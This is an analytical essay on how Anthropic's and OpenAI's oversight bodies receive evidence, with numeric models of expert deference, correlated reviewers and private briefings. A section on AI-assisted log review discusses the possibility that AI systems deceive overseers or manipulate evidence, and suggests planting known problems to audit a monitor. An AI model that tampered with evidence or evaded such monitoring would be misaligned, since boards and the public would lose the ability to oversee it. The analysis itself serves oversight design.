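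The trust acts mainly through the directors it elects. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and does not manage daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A persuader who wants Anthropic to release a particular model therefore gains little by convincing the trustees, unless the decision needs their approval or the directors listen to them.

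The trust has five seats. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a Fortune report, says he filled one of two vacancies and names three other trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

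Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, that trustees have no financial stake in it, and that the trust has expertise in AI safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees will depend more on other people's technical judgement, so it matters whose judgement they hear.

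### Auditors, evaluators and a two-person rule

Some newer checks bring in people from outside the developer. The voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, and Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. After reading Anthropic's registration statement, thezvi expects the company to keep this pledge, but not to slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry does too.

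An auditor who visits once a year mostly examines what the developer has recorded. An evaluator inside the company could see test results before anyone summarises them, and might notice a test that the developer never ran. This helps a board more if the evaluator can report to it without going through the company's managers.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The rule is due to apply from 2 December 2027. It covers single decisions rather than boards, but it too relies on a second person catching what the first one misses.

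### How evidence reaches the overseers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes part of how evidence reaches overseers. In its Risk Reports, the company explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections it uses and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. It publishes the reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

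In April, Anthropic (2026) began requiring regular briefings to the trust. It also gave the trustees the power to get a second opinion by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust must approve the reviewers, but Anthropic still proposes them.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the February 2026 version of the policy, the board and the trust must both approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on a marginal risk assessment. Such an assessment estimates how much danger a model adds to what already exists, rather than its total danger. The estimate depends on what other developers' models can do, so the overseers need evidence from outside the company to check it.

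Trustees and directors also talk to each other. A person familiar with the matter told Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

The table compares what is known about the trust and OpenAI's committee.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence from the developer | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Probably OpenAI's own test results and records, since it runs the models |
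| Evidence from elsewhere | Outside reviews, which the trust can request | Members' own expertise; other sources unclear |
| Contact with the company's board | Trustees often attend its meetings, according to one unnamed source | Christiano attends as an observer |
| Share of evidence from the developer | No known figure | No known figure |
| Use of AI to prepare briefings | Unclear, though Anthropic plans to use AI to analyse some of the underlying records | Unclear |

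Most of the evidence almost certainly starts with the developer in both cases, because only the developer has complete records of how it trained and tested its models. A developer that wanted to steer its overseers would therefore already control much of what they read, though this doesn't mean that the evidence is wrong or was selected to mislead.

### When members defer to experts

OpenAI's committee has at least two members who have spent their careers in machine learning. Their colleagues may reasonably defer to them on technical questions, which would give these two most of the influence.

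Suppose a committee of five is estimating how often a safeguard fails. Three ordinary members make errors with variance v. The other two are experts with evidence four times as precise, so their errors have variance v/4. If the ordinary members defer completely and the experts weigh each other equally, the committee settles on the average of the experts' estimates, which has an error variance of 0.125v. A plain average of all five estimates would do slightly worse, at 0.14v. The best weighting gives 0.091v, so complete deference loses some information but is still better than weighting everyone equally.

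This changes if the experts rely on the same evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their estimates has an error variance of 0.225v, compared with 0.156v for the plain average of all five. In this example, deferring completely to the experts is worse than averaging all five estimates once the correlation exceeds 1/7. Two experts who have read the same test results could easily exceed that level, so their colleagues need to know what evidence each expert has seen as well as how accurate each one is.

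The DeGroot model probably exaggerates how long one expert can dominate a real committee. It assumes that members never change how much weight they give each other's opinions, but real members can ask an expert to justify his estimate and listen less if he can't. They can also follow different people on different questions, such as a former general on security and a lawyer on legal duties. Neither helps much if a question is so technical that only the expert can judge the answer.

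The dominant expert for Anthropic's trust might be someone outside it. If the trustees all rely on one company scientist to explain a Risk Report, that scientist may influence their opinions more than the chair does. An outside reviewer could give them a second explanation, which is a good reason for the trustees to use their power to request one.

### Many readers of one report

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Directors, trustees, auditors and outside researchers may all read the same system card or Risk Report. Each can catch mistakes in its reasoning, but none can learn from it about a flaw that the developer's tests missed.

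Let q be the chance that a serious flaw leaves no trace in the report. If it does leave a trace, let m be the chance that any one reader misses it, and suppose that n readers make their mistakes independently. Then

chance that everyone misses the flaw = q + (1 − q)mⁿ.

The table shows the result when q is 10 per cent and m is 20 per cent.

| Who examines the model | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
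|---|---|
| One reader | 28% |
| Two readers | 14% |
| Four readers | 10.1% |
| Twenty readers | 10.0% |
| Three readers and one person who reads the report and also runs tests | 5.1% |

The tester in the last row finds half of the flaws that the report doesn't reveal. Replacing one of four readers with the tester halves the chance of failure, whereas adding sixteen more readers barely changes it. A second reader is still well worth having, because a single reader misses many flaws that appear in the report.

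The formula overestimates the readers because people with similar training will often overlook the same weak argument, but it also underestimates them because a specialist may already know something about the model that isn't in the report. Publication helps because people the developer would never have consulted can compare the report with their own experience. Redactions limit this benefit. According to GovAI, the February policy requires an independent review when a report has significant redactions, but only for models above a very high level of capability.

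People can also mistake agreement among a report's readers for extra evidence. If the board, the trust and an auditor all call a model safe after reading the same report, an outsider may count three favourable judgements. These show that three groups found the reasoning convincing, but they add no evidence about whether the tests were any good.

### Private briefings

A developer that briefs members one at a time can tell them different things. Kerman and colleagues' formulas show how the potential gain depends on the size of the body. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each member starts 30 per cent sure that a proposal is good and approves it if she becomes at least 50 per cent sure.

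| Members | Votes needed | Highest chance of approval with one shared report | With private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| 7 | 4 | 60% | 83% |

These sizes match real bodies at Anthropic, although the voting rules are assumptions. Its board has seven members and a two-person safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust has five members when full and four with one seat empty. If both members of a two-person committee must agree, the developer gains nothing by briefing them separately, because it always has to convince both. On a larger body, it needs to convince only some of the members.

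A release's sponsor has fewer members to persuade if the board includes executives who already favour it. Anthropic's directors include its chief executive and its president. If two members of any seven-member board already favour a release, the sponsor needs only two votes from the other five. With private reports, the sponsor could win every time under the same assumptions. It would give favourable reports to all five when the proposal was good and to two of them, picked at random, when it was bad. A member with a favourable report would be about 52 per cent sure that the proposal was good, which is enough for her to approve.

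A real board will usually be much harder to fool in this way. Directors normally receive the same papers and discuss them together, and would notice if two colleagues' reports contradicted each other. The sponsor would also have to plan the reports before knowing what the tests would find, and a member would have to overlook that her vote matters only when the proposal is bad. These conditions are so demanding that the table is best read as an upper limit.

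Ordinary seeding is more plausible. Someone only has to call one or two members before the meeting, and everything the caller says can be true. Anthropic's policy requires regular briefings to the trust, but it is unclear whether all the trustees attend them together. Attending together lets each trustee hear her colleagues' questions as well as the answers. If they don't, every trustee should at least compare notes with all the others before deciding, since doing so with only a few may not help.

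### An AI system behind the evidence

The shared adviser in the earlier model answers members' questions, but at Anthropic, AI may also shape the evidence before any overseer sees it. The company plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles for its models. Its Risk Reports will include the noteworthy findings. If the AI misses a problem, the board, the trust and outside reviewers may never learn of it.

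Reading the raw logs might not reveal the error. Suppose a million log entries include 100 that should worry the board, and the AI finds 90 of them. If an overseer reads 1,000 of the remaining entries at random, she has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten it missed. She would learn more by having someone secretly plant 100 known problems in the logs and counting how many the AI finds. This would give her a rough idea of how often the AI misses problems, though real ones may be harder to recognise than planted ones.

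Anthropic warns that AI systems might in the future do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and might be very good at deceiving people and manipulating evidence. If that happens, it recommends that developers follow very high standards of evidence and consider carefully whether AI systems could have tampered with what they are reading. There is no known case of an AI system deliberately steering an oversight board through its members' discussions.

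It is also unclear whether members of either body use AI to read their papers. If several used the same system, the assumptions of the shared-adviser model would fit them fairly well. Kim and colleagues' results on AI judges suggest that an overseer who used the developer's own AI model to check a report on that model could miss errors the model would have made itself.

Members may be aware of some of these dangers. According to UA.News, Anthropic noted that Stubbs has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI, because models may give different answers to the same question. Asking the question again can expose that kind of error, but not a mistake that the system makes every time.

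### Reasons to be less worried

Overseers have several advantages over the people in the models and experiments. For example, they can demand the underlying evidence, such as the complete record of a failed test. These requests are most useful when a member knows what to ask for, so a technical expert can help a committee even if the other members never adopt the expert's opinion.

Boards also decide by vote, and may do so after a single meeting, which leaves a fixed source little time to persuade the members. Voting gives less protection if the developer has already spoken to most of them.

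Committee and board members usually know where a report came from and what its author wants. Unlike the naive receivers in Levy and colleagues' theorem, they can treat a developer's favourable report with more caution than an unfavourable one. But missing evidence is harder to allow for than a motive, because an overseer who knows that the developer wants approval still can't tell which tests it chose not to run.

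Legal duties give directors another reason to be careful. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. OpenAI made governance commitments in connection with year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

These duties may protect the public less than they seem to. Anthropic says it created the trust partly because being a public benefit corporation allows directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. A director who worries about blame may also prefer to follow a recognised expert, because that is easy to defend later, even when checking the expert's evidence would protect the public better.

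Together, these advantages make an expert board unlikely to behave like a group of fully naive learners. They protect it much less against a developer that decides what to test and how to describe the results, because even a perfectly rational board can judge only the evidence it has.

### Why several overseers may not be several checks

A developer with a board, a safety committee, a trust and an auditor may have fewer than four separate checks, because some of these bodies may share members. Bret Taylor chairs both the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of the company it controls, so if both boards approve a plan, his judgement may have counted twice. This kind of overlap can also be useful, since a shared member can tell one board what the other has heard.

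Oversight bodies may also help choose one another's members. Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors, and the company has a say in choosing new trustees. People who select their colleagues tend to pick those whose judgement they already trust, which could leave the two bodies with similar blind spots. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though the link doesn't mean that either body controls the other.

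The order in which bodies decide matters too. Anthropic requires both the board and the trust to approve certain reports. This resembles the two-member committee in Caillaud and Tirole's model, where the stricter member may approve without reading the report because the other has approved. If the trust followed the board in this way, releases would go ahead as if the trust had no vote. The trustees can avoid this by recording their own judgement before they learn the board's, but that takes discipline if they often attend its meetings.

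Outside auditors could have the same weakness if several developers hire the same few firms. A method that misses one kind of flaw would then miss it across the industry, and the companies' clean audits would seem to confirm one another.

The EU's two-person rule shows how much separate judgement can achieve. Suppose 5 per cent of false matches involve people who look so alike in the images that every reviewer would confirm the match, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the rest. One reviewer would confirm 9.8 per cent of false matches, and two working separately would both confirm 5.2 per cent. If their errors were fully independent, they would both confirm only about 1 per cent. Adding a third reviewer would lower the 5.2 per cent only to 5.0 per cent, so an organisation that wanted to do better would need a clearer image or other evidence of the person's identity.
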